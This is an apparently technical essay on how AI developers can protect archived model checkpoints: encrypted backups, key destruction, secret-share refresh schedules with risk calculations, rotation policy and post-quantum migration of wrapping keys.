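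Snapshots of a virtual machine can be more dangerous, because they may include its memory. A snapshot or crash dump taken while the machine was decrypting a checkpoint can contain the unencrypted data key and part of the decrypted weights.

In an S3 bucket with versioning, an ordinary delete request only hides the object behind a marker and keeps the older versions. Even when the developer permanently deletes a version, S3 doesn't delete its replicas in other buckets, which protects them from malicious or mistaken deletion. The compliance-mode lock described earlier is a harder problem, because if someone steals a locked checkpoint's data key, the developer can't destroy the old encrypted file until the lock expires.

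Overwriting a header may also fail on a flash drive, because the drive may write the new bytes to a fresh cell and leave the old ones where they were. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) points out that flash drives spread writes over spare cells that the computer cannot address. In its example, a drive offers 900 GB but physically holds 1,024 GB, and user data may be anywhere in the 1,024 GB.

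### Backups of keyholders' shares

Share refresh depends on keyholders erasing their old shares, and an ordinary nightly backup of their machines defeats it. If the five keyholders refresh every week and the company keeps backups for 90 days, the backup system holds shares from about 13 epochs at any time. Someone who breaks into it once can take three shares from the same epoch and rebuild the wrapping key without breaking into any keyholder's machine.

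Separate backup systems are better but still undo the refresh. A mobile adversary who breaks into one keyholder's backups this month and two others' over the following weeks will find shares from the same epoch in all three. The attacker has 90 days to collect them instead of one week. If the backups never expire, refreshing the shares does not limit the attacker's time at all.

Keyholders should therefore leave their shares out of backups and virtual machine snapshots. If a machine fails, the others can still restore its share with the repair protocol described earlier.

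Suppose each keyholder has a 2% chance of losing its share between two refreshes, which is pessimistic for a weekly refresh. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing three or more of five shares in the same epoch is about 1 in 13,000. With a 3-of-7 split, the key survives unless at least five shares are lost, and the chance of that is about 1 in 15 million. A thief still needs three shares, but can try to steal them from seven keyholders instead of five.

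The weak point is that a single fault, such as a bad software update, could erase all seven shares at once. Keyholders can reduce this risk by installing updates at different times and using different hardware. A developer that still wants a backup can encrypt each share under a short-lived key that the keyholder replaces at every refresh, a method that dates from the 1990s.

### Deleting a file by destroying its key

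In the first of the four thefts, the developer made a stolen tape useless without touching it. *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) uses the same idea to let users delete a file from every backup tape without mounting any of them. The system encrypts each file under its own random key before writing it to tape, and deletes the file by erasing the key.

A key can also expire on a schedule. In one of their examples, the system creates a new key for a document every month and keeps the last 12 expired keys. Each month it deletes the oldest, so all backups more than about a year old become unreadable. An AI developer could treat the intermediate checkpoints of a training run this way.

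The keys themselves need a backup, because a disk crash would otherwise make every tape useless. But a plain copy of the keys on tape would make deletion impossible. Boneh and Lipton resolve this with a master key that changes at every backup:

1. The system draws a new master key.
2. It erases the previous master key from the file that lists all the keys.
3. It encrypts this list under the new master key and writes it to tape.
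4. It stores the new master key somewhere other than the tape, and the operator destroys every copy of the previous one.

A deleted file's key is still on the previous tape, in the previous version of the key list. Nobody can read that version once the operator destroys its master key. With daily backups, a deletion becomes final within 24 hours.

In the terms used here, the master key is a wrapping key and the list is a collection of headers. Rewrapping can therefore be used to delete checkpoints as well as to respond to a stolen wrapping key. If the developer rewraps only the headers it wants to keep and then destroys the old wrapping key, every other checkpoint becomes unreadable on every tape at once.

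Boneh and Lipton suggest that the operator write the master key on paper, or that an outside server hold a key that decrypts the master key and replace that key every day. They also propose k-of-n sharing among several such servers, so that a few dishonest servers cannot recover an old master key and the current one is not lost if a few servers crash.

Within months, Tim May (1996) objected on the Cypherpunks mailing list that the method "just transfers the problem" from one set of data to another, since keys are also data. He expected many internet providers to keep backups of the disk with the keys. He was right that someone still has to find and destroy every copy of the key. But what must be destroyed is now a single wrapping key instead of petabytes of files, and that key can stay inside a few devices that never export it.

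Radia Perlman notes in *File System Design with Assured Delete* that making data recoverable after a disaster takes many copies in many places, which makes the data hard to delete. Perlman proposes an "ephemerizer", a third party that needs little trust, to keep short-lived keys and then reliably destroy them. The file system's owner can then make as many backups as they like.

### What counts as destroying a key

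The US standards institute NIST calls this method cryptographic erase. It takes a fraction of a second whatever the size of the drive, and for cloud storage it may be the only option, because the customer can't reach the physical disks. In the July 2025 draft of NIST's current guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest considering it under conditions that include these:

- The owner encrypted all the data, including virtual copies, before storing it.
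- The owner knows where the keys are on the device, including any wrapping keys, and can erase those places properly.
- The owner erases every copy of the keys that encrypt the data.

The first condition rules out a checkpoint that the training cluster wrote to disk in plaintext and encrypted later. The last condition is the hardest to meet. The draft advises against trusting cryptographic erase if the keys are backed up outside the device, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where it kept those copies. It also recommends a second erasure method when ordinary software manages the keys, because such software tends to leave them in the file system.

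The final version of NIST's new guidelines replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. According to NIST's announcement, the new edition allows more types of key to be used for cryptographic erase and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. This matters to a developer with a split wrapping key, because all of the developer's keys are outside the storage device.

No test can show that a key no longer exists anywhere, because copying it leaves no mark on the original. Suhler (2024), in *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution*, raises this as an open question about drives that use many keys. Checking even one drive can be difficult, because cryptographic erase can invalidate its error-correcting codes and make later reads fail. Even a successful read would not show whether the key is stored elsewhere.

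A developer can only collect evidence that an old key is gone. The evidence is fairly good if an HSM created the key, never exported it and logged its deletion, and nobody backed up the HSM. It is weaker if three keyholders say they erased their shares, and there is most doubt about a wrapping key that machines have rebuilt in memory many times. The stronger the evidence, the more confidently the developer can treat a stolen tape as unreadable.

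### Keeping a model for ever

Keeping few copies and destroying keys early reduces the risk of theft, but one mistake in destroying keys can lose a model that cost a great deal to train. Some developers have also promised to preserve their models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It made the same commitment for models that it uses significantly within the company from then on.

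Such a promise sets no end date for custody. Scheduled expiry, as Boneh and Lipton describe it, still suits intermediate checkpoints, but the key to a released model must outlast the staff who created it, the devices that store it and perhaps the algorithms that use it. Preservation also requires backups at several sites, and each full re-encryption must replace them all.

Each re-encryption adds a chance of missing an old copy. If that chance is 1% and re-encryption happens yearly, the chance of missing at least one copy over 20 years is about 18%. This is a reason to re-encrypt only when a data key may have leaked, and to keep a register of copies from the first day.

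The promise does not conflict with destroying old keys, as long as the developer first tests the new file and every new backup. Until then, the developer has to keep the old backup, even though a thief with the old key could decrypt it if they obtained a copy.

### Splitting the checkpoint itself

The encryption could also fail over decades. Smith (2024), in *Long-Term Secure Archival Using Proactively Secret-Shared Datastores*, considers re-encryption clearly insufficient against thieves who copy encrypted files now and wait for a way to decrypt them, such as a mathematical advance or poor key management. AES has withstood more than 20 years of attempts to break it, but nobody has proved it secure. A proof would also have to show that P is not equal to NP, which remains an open problem.

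Smith proposes storing the checkpoint without an encryption key. The owner splits the data itself by secret sharing and gives one share to each of several independent storage providers, which refresh their shares about once a year or after a security incident. Rebuilding the checkpoint takes k shares, and no future key or computer would let a thief recover it from fewer.

The drawback is size, since the 14 TB checkpoint takes up 70 TB in a 3-of-5 split and a refresh moves 280 TB, as calculated earlier. Each provider sends 56 TB of that, which takes 12.4 hours at 10 Gbit/s. At the $0.11 per gigabyte cited earlier for outgoing data, a refresh costs about $31,000. Refreshing a thousand checkpoints would cost $31 million and take 17 months, so the providers could not refresh them all every year.

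Other ways to split a file take less storage. The developer can store a random 14 TB string at one site and the XOR of that string and the file at another. To refresh, one site sends the other a fresh random string, and both XOR it into what they have. But losing either part destroys the checkpoint. The developer can also put two pieces of the file into each polynomial instead of one. This halves the size of each share, and two shares still reveal nothing, but rebuilding the file then takes four of the five.

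| How the developer stores the 14 TB | Total stored | Moved at each refresh | Losses it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three encrypted copies, with the wrapping key split 3-of-5 | 42 TB | About 3 kB | Two copies, two key shares |
| Two parts that XOR to the file | 28 TB | 14 TB | None |
| Five shares, two pieces per polynomial | 35 TB | 140 TB | One share |
| Five shares, 3-of-5 | 70 TB | 280 TB | Two shares |

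Limiting the method to the weights of released models makes it much cheaper. Ten 2 TB models split into 3-of-5 shares would take up 100 TB. Refreshing the shares would move 400 TB and cost about $44,000, which a large AI company could afford.

Here too, an attacker could record a refresh and later break its encryption, as Brendel and Demirel point out in *Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing*. Only a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, rules this out completely. The providers would need 280 TB of such keys for every refresh of the example checkpoint. The paper says couriers have mostly carried such keys on disks, and calls this cumbersome.

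Their own design arranges the servers in clusters that communicate through a few hub machines, so fewer pairs of servers need a private channel. The hubs also reduce traffic by combining the encrypted pieces they forward. However, only ordinary encryption protects those pieces from the hubs.

For an AI developer, the strongest argument for splitting the data may be that it leaves no short key to steal. A thief who wants the weights has to take three shares of 2 TB each, so limits on outgoing bandwidth become useful again. But a refresh sends terabytes out of every site, so the limits would need an exception for it, and an intruder could try to hide a theft in that traffic.

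Forgotten copies are still a problem when the data is split. Brendel and Demirel assume that honest servers securely delete their old shares, but a provider's own snapshots can break that assumption, just as a backup of a 32-byte share does. A thief who obtains three forgotten snapshots from the same epoch can rebuild the model without a key.

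## When should each layer be changed?

A developer can change a key on a schedule or because something has gone wrong. Much of the official advice on schedules concerns keys that encrypt new data every day. Only part of that advice applies to checkpoints, because a training cluster writes each one once and staff may not open an archived one for years.

### Official key lifetimes

The usual reference is NIST's Special Publication 800-57 Part 1. Revision 5, from 2020, is still in force, according to the security company Encryption Consulting. Barker and Barker (2025) announced a draft of Revision 6, which was open for comment until February 2026.

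NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) gives each key a cryptoperiod, the time for which an organisation may use it. A symmetric key has one period for encrypting and another, often longer, for decrypting. A checkpoint's data key has an encryption period of minutes and a decryption period of years.

How long a key should stay in use depends on factors such as staff turnover, the number of copies of the key, how long the data must stay secret, how people replace the key, and new threats such as quantum computers. NIST calls its suggested periods rough guidelines and bases them more on how well organisations guard their keys than on the strength of the cipher. For example, it distinguishes between one year and two mainly because an intruder is more likely to reach a key within two years.

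| Key | How long it may encrypt | How long it may decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Data key for messages in transit | About a day or a week for large volumes, otherwise up to two years | Up to three years longer |
| Wrapping key for sending keys | About a day or a week for very large numbers of keys, otherwise up to two years | Up to three years longer |
| Data key for stored data | Depends on the amount of data, for example one file | As long as the data must stay secret or available |
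| Wrapping key for stored keys | Depends on the number of keys it wraps | As long as anyone needs those keys |

An archived checkpoint falls under the last two rows, which give no number of years. According to Barker and Barker, the draft newly separates key storage from key establishment (agreeing on or sending keys), so an auditor working from Revision 5 may expect a shorter life for the wrapping key. NIST also warns that data kept for a very long time may eventually need to be re-encrypted under a new data key or with a stronger algorithm.

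PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires companies to define a cryptoperiod for each type of key and to have a process for changing keys when it ends (reproduced in WithPCI's *3.7.4 Cryptographic key changes for expired keys*). The software vendor or the key's owner chooses the length, not the standard. The next rule, reproduced in WithPCI's *3.7.5 Retirement, replacement, or destruction of cryptographic keys*, also requires companies to retire, replace or destroy a key when they suspect it has been compromised, or when someone who knew a "cleartext key component" leaves.

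These rules protect card data, not model weights, but a share that a keyholder can read is arguably a cleartext key component. On a strict reading, a developer that followed them would replace the wrapping key whenever such a keyholder left, rather than only resharing it, because resharing keeps the same key.

### Which reasons for a schedule apply to a checkpoint?

A schedule can limit how much data one key protects, limit how long attackers have to steal it, give staff practice, and satisfy auditors.

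The amount of data hardly affects when keys need changing. Each checkpoint already has its own data key, in line with NIST's advice to limit a key to about one file. The wrapping key could reach its limit if the developer designs the headers badly. With random 12-byte nonces, NIST allows 2³² AES-GCM encryptions per key. A cluster that writes 967 checkpoints a day, with one header each, would take 12,000 years to reach that limit. If it gave every 64 MiB chunk its own data key and wrapped each key directly, it would reach the limit in three weeks.

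Limiting the time for theft is a good reason to change a layer on a schedule, but it matters more for some layers than others. Attackers can try to break into the keyholders' machines on any day, whether or not anyone is using the key. An archived checkpoint's data key isn't in any machine's memory, so another year without use adds almost no risk. It is better to change that key after a certain number of machines have received it than on a set date.

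Practice is useful at every layer. NIST requires a written recovery plan for stolen keys, which should include an inventory of every key and its location. A developer that has never rewrapped its archive may not discover missing headers until an emergency. If an HSM does the rewrapping, a yearly exercise covering a thousand headers is easy. If keyholders must rebuild a split key on a server, the exercise exposes that key, so it is safer to practise on a test archive with its own wrapping key. One old checkpoint is enough for practising full re-encryption.

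Audits matter only if a contract or law requires them. Even then, an owner who is allowed to set a data key's lifetime could define it as ending when someone deletes the checkpoint or suspects a leak. This would match NIST's draft, though an auditor may still ask for a fixed period.

### How often should keyholders refresh their shares?

Suppose that five keyholders each have a 10% chance per year of losing their share to the same attacker, independently of one another. Any three shares from the same epoch are enough. If p is the chance that one keyholder loses its share during an epoch, the attacker gets the key in that epoch with probability

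10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover the theft of exactly three, four and five shares. Without a refresh, the five years are a single epoch, so p = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%, and the attacker has a 33% chance of getting the key. With a quarterly refresh, p is 2.6%, and the attacker's chance of getting the key is 0.017% per quarter, or 0.34% over 20 quarters. With a weekly refresh, the chance over 260 weeks is about 0.002%.

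Shorter epochs reduce the risk because three thefts have to happen within the same epoch. Halving the length of an epoch cuts the chance of three thefts in any one epoch to about an eighth but doubles the number of epochs, so the total risk falls to about a quarter.

The keyholders may also have a flaw in common, such as a vulnerability in an operating system that all five run. If the attacker has a 1% chance per year of using it to take all five shares at once, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%, however often the keyholders refresh.

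| Refresh | Key stolen through separate break-ins | Key stolen either way |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 37% |
| Yearly | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| Quarterly | 0.34% | 5.2% |
| Monthly | 0.04% | 4.9% |
| Weekly | 0.002% | 4.9% |

Refreshing weekly instead of quarterly lowers the total by only 0.3 percentage points. Halving the chance of the shared flaw lowers it by about 2.4 points, so once the developer refreshes a few times a year, it gains more by using different operating systems, hardware and administrators.

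The 10% and 1% are assumptions, and real break-ins are rarely independent. The model also assumes that each refresh removes any intruder. If intruders stay for six months before anyone notices, even a weekly refresh leaves a risk of about 3% from separate break-ins, over a thousand times the figure in the table. Regularly reinstalling the keyholders' software may therefore matter more than refreshing their shares more often.

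### The dispute over routine rotation

The main reason to change a layer on a schedule is that thefts can go unnoticed. NIST calls an undetected compromise the worst kind and holds that short cryptoperiods generally improve security. A developer can't respond to a theft it doesn't know about, but scheduled changes still limit the damage. NIST also mentions updating shares frequently as a way to keep a key from leaving a lasting trace in a computer's memory.

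Vendors add that making changes regularly keeps an organisation able to make them. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Chris Hickman, chief security officer of Keyfactor, says that companies can no longer treat cryptography as something they install once and leave alone. Keyfactor sells tools for managing keys and certificates, so it has an interest in this view.

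Amazon Web Services argues against routine rotation and advises customers not to rotate wrapping keys unless a rule requires it. NIST shares some of these doubts. It warns that when people distribute keys by hand, changing them more often may expose them more often, and it prefers a few well-controlled changes to many careless ones. It also says that short periods between changes may be counterproductive where mistakes are likely and an outage would be very harmful. Routine rotation can also give false assurance, because a developer that rewraps its headers every year may come to believe that a data key stolen three years ago no longer matters.

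A 2023 incident shows the risks of both rotating keys by hand and not rotating them. Hackers whom US officials linked to China forged login tokens with a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and read email at US government agencies. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, found that Microsoft had rotated such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to that process. Stopping left the old key usable for years. Automatic rotation would have addressed both problems.

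The lesson applies only partly to checkpoints, because an old data key still decrypts an old copy of the file, whereas a stolen signing key is useless once every service rejects it. The closest equivalents in the example are the keys that keyholders use to sign their messages, and those do benefit from scheduled rotation.

In 2022, a thief took encrypted company credentials from LastPass in one break-in and got into its backups in another. Replacing those credentials after the first break-in might have stopped the second, but an annual rotation could easily have come too late. The case supports rotating credentials after an incident more than rotating them on a fixed schedule.

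The model can also include the risk of the refresh itself. Suppose each refresh has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the key, perhaps through a half-finished handover like those described earlier.

| Refresh | Key stolen through separate break-ins | Key destroyed by a refresh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 0.34% | 0.20% | 0.54% |
| Every two months | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.45% |
| Monthly | 0.04% | 0.60% | 0.64% |
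| Weekly | 0.002% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

If losing the key is as bad as having it stolen, the best interval between share refreshes is about two months. It falls to about two weeks if only one refresh in a million fails. Frequent refresh is therefore too risky when done manually, as critics argue, but advocates are right to favor it when the procedure is automated and waits for every keyholder to confirm before anyone erases a share.

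The case for a fixed schedule is weaker for the other layers. Replacing the wrapping key every year or two is reasonable if an HSM can do it without exposing the data keys, and if the developer destroys the old key and headers. Routinely re-encrypting a full archive looks hard to justify because each round exposes the weights and leaves more old copies to find.

### What each event requires

A known event is a better guide than a date, because it shows which layer is at risk.

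| Event | Shares | Wrapping key | Data key and file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keyholder leaves | Reshare without that person | Replace if three shares from one epoch may survive, or if the person may have seen the whole key | Replace if the person may have copied the data key |
| An attacker breaks into a keyholder's machine | Reinstall the machine, then refresh | Replace if the attacker may have three shares from one epoch | Replace if the machine also opened checkpoints |
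| The wrapping key leaks | Split the new key afresh | Replace, rewrap every header and destroy the old ones | Replace if the thief may have copied the header |
| A data key leaks | Keep | Keep, unless it was on the same machine | Re-encrypt that checkpoint and destroy old encrypted copies |
| A public-key algorithm weakens | Move the keyholders' messages to a new algorithm | Replace if those messages or the headers used the old algorithm | Replace if someone may have copied a vulnerable header |
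| AES weakens | Keep, but protect messages with another cipher | Replace and use another cipher for the headers | Re-encrypt every checkpoint with another cipher |

After a breach of one keyholder's machine, the keyholders should refresh their shares as soon as administrators have cleaned the machine, even though one share alone reveals nothing. In the model, an attacker who already has one share has a 0.39% chance of getting at least two more by the end of the quarter, 23 times the risk in an average quarter.

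Once a key has leaked, NIST requires its owner to stop encrypting with it and revoke it, but allows controlled use of the key to decrypt existing data. Rewrapping depends on this exception, because a developer that destroys a leaked wrapping key can no longer decrypt any checkpoint whose header it hasn't yet rewrapped.

Often the developer won't know how far an intruder got. Without a trustworthy HSM log, it is safest to assume that the intruder reached the next layer too. Re-encrypting on that assumption is practical for a few released models, but with a thousand intermediate checkpoints it may be wiser to delete those that nobody needs.

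### Moving the wrapping keys to post-quantum methods

Of the events on this list, only the weakening of an algorithm already has official deadlines. A quantum computer would affect public-key methods much more than AES. Shor's algorithm could solve the discrete logarithm problem efficiently, and a larger key would help little. The best general quantum attack on AES is Grover's search, which finds one key among N in about √N steps, or about 2¹²⁸ steps for AES-256. These steps must mostly run one after another, so a million quantum computers would finish only a thousand times sooner than one.

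In slides from March, Regenscheid (2026) of NIST confirmed that approved symmetric ciphers with at least 128-bit security remain approved. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) sets out NIST's plan to discourage the use of quantum-vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still lists that document as a draft.

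Other deadlines have moved closer. Otto reports the US government's and Google's dates, and Anthropic (2026) announced its own deadline in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December.

| Who | Deadline | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Their own systems, with critical ones earlier |
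| Google | 2029 | Its own systems |
| US federal agencies | 2030, previously 2035 | Complete the transition |

Anthropic and OpenAI brought their dates forward by several years because researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, but they say NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. This suggests that the problem lies in older public-key methods. Three US government bodies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly.

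This gives developers with ElGamal headers a different reason to hurry. Until now, the argument depended on a large quantum computer, which nobody had built. A possible attack using an ordinary computer is now worth planning for, although nothing public shows that one exists for ElGamal.

AES has held up much better. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, found with Claude Mythos Preview. The attack covers seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 and is 200 to 800 times faster than an earlier one, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). But it still requires the victim to encrypt an impractical amount of data chosen by the attacker. An attacker has little opportunity to choose the data when the victim is encrypting trained weights, and AES-256 has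 14 rounds.

The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, sees no threat to AES and thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack is perhaps more significant. The model had more success against its other target, the proposed post-quantum signature scheme HAWK. It found a way to recover the key of HAWK-256, a small test version, in under four hours on a 96-core server.

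On 30 November, Anthropic published four AI-written papers on lattice problems. One describes a new quantum attack on ML-KEM, the natural replacement for ElGamal in headers, and on the signature standard ML-DSA. The other three support the security of such systems. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports a review panel's estimate that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The panel found no new attack for ordinary computers but expects researchers to improve the quantum one. It advises organisations to keep migrating, use the highest security level available, and combine schemes based on different mathematics.

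Following this advice in the header takes little storage. The software splits the data key into two parts by XOR, as KSS does, then encrypts one part with ML-KEM and the other with HQC, a scheme based on error-correcting codes that NIST has chosen as a backup. A thief must break both schemes to recover the key. At the highest security levels, the header would be about 16 kB, or 16 MB for a thousand checkpoints.

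The newest updatable encryption schemes are a riskier choice. In August 2026, Naskrecki used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions (*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*). One was an updatable encryption scheme that let an attacker recover the old decryption key. The flaws were in the schemes' designs, not in the underlying mathematical problems. This is another reason to prefer plain or nested AES for the file itself.

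In the running example, the wrapping key is an AES key, so the headers contain no public-key encryption. The messages between keyholders are the weak point. An attacker who recorded a refresh and later decrypted it would learn only how the shares had changed, but a decrypted handover would reveal the key. In the modulo-101 example, new keyholder 1 received the pieces 99 and 42, and new keyholder 2 received 8 and 49. From those four numbers, anyone can compute the shares 55 and 68, and then the key, 42. The messages that first delivered the shares would also reveal the key if decrypted. If the keyholders use Feldman's commitments, someone who can solve the discrete logarithm can compute the key from the commitments, without the messages.

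The developer should move the keyholders' messages to a post-quantum method and replace any Feldman commitments with Pedersen's before generating a new wrapping key. It should then distribute shares of the new key, rewrap the headers under it and destroy the old headers. Refreshing or resharing the old key over the new connections would not help, because an attacker may already have recorded enough to compute that key.

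If headers that used ElGamal were stored on someone else's machines, the developer should migrate them before anything else, re-encrypt their checkpoints and destroy the old files. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

A hardware security module (HSM) accepts only firmware with a valid signature from its maker, and NSA warns that the algorithms used for these signatures can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. An HSM for an archive may stay in use for a decade, so a developer buying one in 2027 should ask whether it already checks its firmware with a post-quantum signature.
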